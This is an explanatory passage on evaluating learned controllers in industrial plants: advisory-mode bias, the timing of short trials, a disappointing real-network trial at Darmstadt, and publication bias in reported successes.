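During the six months of advice at Yokkaichi, engineers could see how the accepted settings affected the plant when they moved real valves, which a silent run can't show. But operators chose which settings to accept, so the results make the controller's judgement look better than it was.

Suppose a controller gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 50 are bad. Operators reject 40 of the bad ones and 90 of the good ones, and carry out the other 870. Only 10 of those, or about 1.1%, are bad. Under direct control, all 1,000 would be carried out, and 5% would be bad. Because the operators caught most of the bad advice, the error rate among the actions they carried out understates the controller's own error rate by more than a factor of four.

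Delay has the opposite effect. If software issues new settings every five minutes and an operator enters them every 15, the plant receives at most a third of them, and some arrive after conditions have changed. The plant then drifts from the controller's planned path, and the controller's next advice responds to conditions that it and the operator created together. At Yokkaichi, staff said that the controller can operate both valves at once but a person can't. Hand-entered advice therefore couldn't fully test one of the controller's main advantages.

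Rejected advice is worth recording, but a rejection doesn't prove that the advice was bad. Operators may turn down an unfamiliar action that would have saved energy, and a developer who treats every rejection as an error will train the controller to copy the operators. Acceptance can also mislead if a busy operator stops checking the advice. To help interpret these decisions, engineers can log the reason for each rejection and the delay before each accepted action.

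*Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) uses "advisor mode" for a test that replays logs with no operator involved, so the term needs checking.

### Why a plant can try a controller for a day

A slow process gives people time to notice a bad action and undo it. When a controller changes a setting, the temperature in a simple system approaches its new level gradually, and:

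time to reach the limit = −τ · ln(1 − m / D)

Here m is the margin between the current temperature and the limit, D is how far the temperature would eventually move, and τ is the time it takes to complete about 63% of that move. Suppose a bad setting would eventually warm the water by 5°C, the limit is 2°C away and τ is an hour. The water reaches the limit after about 31 minutes, which leaves time for six checks at five-minute intervals. By comparison, the drifting car in the earlier example left its lane in just over four seconds.

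Switching back also undoes most of the harm, since the water cools again, whereas nobody can undo a collision. Engineers can therefore let a controller run for an afternoon and stop it if the results are poor. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) reports that a learned controller could safely regulate conditions on a server floor within a few hours.

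Short trials also work because energy use is easy to measure every hour, so a modest saving becomes visible within weeks. They reveal much less about rare events, such as a pump failing on the hottest day of the year, and they can miss wear, which may take months to show. Pressure can rise faster than an operator can react, so ENEOS kept its interlocks independent of the AI.

### A trial that went badly, and the ones nobody hears about

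*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports a disappointing result from a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. A learned controller ran a heating network with two combined heat and power units, a boiler and heat storage. Its developers had trained it in a simulator calibrated with measurements from the real system.

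| | Simulation, 90 days: rules | Simulation, 90 days: learned | Real network, 3 days: rules | Real network, 3 days: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

The learned controller cut costs by 18% in simulation but raised them by 4% on the real equipment. Three days are too few to settle which controller is cheaper, especially since the two trials began from different storage temperatures. Still, the tripled temperature shortfall is a reason not to go straight from a simulator to continuous use.

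In production mode, the network's conventional controller took over if the middle of the buffer tank fell below 45°C or rose above 85°C, and the learned controller resumed when the temperature recovered. This rule protected the equipment but couldn't ensure good service, because the target at the top of the tank was 70°C and the learned controller could miss it by several degrees without triggering the rule. A company deciding whether to continue a trial needs a second, stricter limit for performance.

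Recent publications rarely give criteria for advancing a controller to the next stage or for stopping it. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) gives entry criteria for data-centre controllers. In a simulated copy of the facility, a candidate must save energy while keeping the air entering the servers at 18 to 27°C and 30 to 60% relative humidity. For a much larger industrial deployment, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa (2025) describes three phases of expansion but gives no thresholds for moving between them or for stopping. It reports that the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that removes acid gases) and about 5% less electricity, but the evaluation was still under way.

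Independent evidence is also limited. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) finds a persistent gap between success in simulation and industrial use, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments lags behind the development of algorithms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies Luo and colleagues' work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

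Nearly all the successes on live equipment come from companies that built or sell the systems, or from their customers. None of their accounts reports an injury or damaged equipment. That is encouraging, but robotaxi companies must report crashes to NHTSA, while these companies chose what to announce. The effect of that choice can be large:

share of published trials that succeeded = s · p / (s · p + (1 − s) · q)

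Here s is the share of trials that succeed, p is the chance that a company publishes a success, and q is the chance that it publishes a failure. If half of all trials succeed, and companies publish 80% of successes and 5% of failures, then 94% of published trials are successes. If only one trial in five succeeds, and the publication rates stay the same, 80% of published trials are still successes.

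The announcements therefore show that direct control can work, sometimes for years, but not how likely it is to work at another plant. The reported savings may also be larger than is typical, since a company is more likely to publicise its best site than its average one. Companies could make their successes far more informative by announcing each trial, with its criteria for passing and stopping, before it starts.
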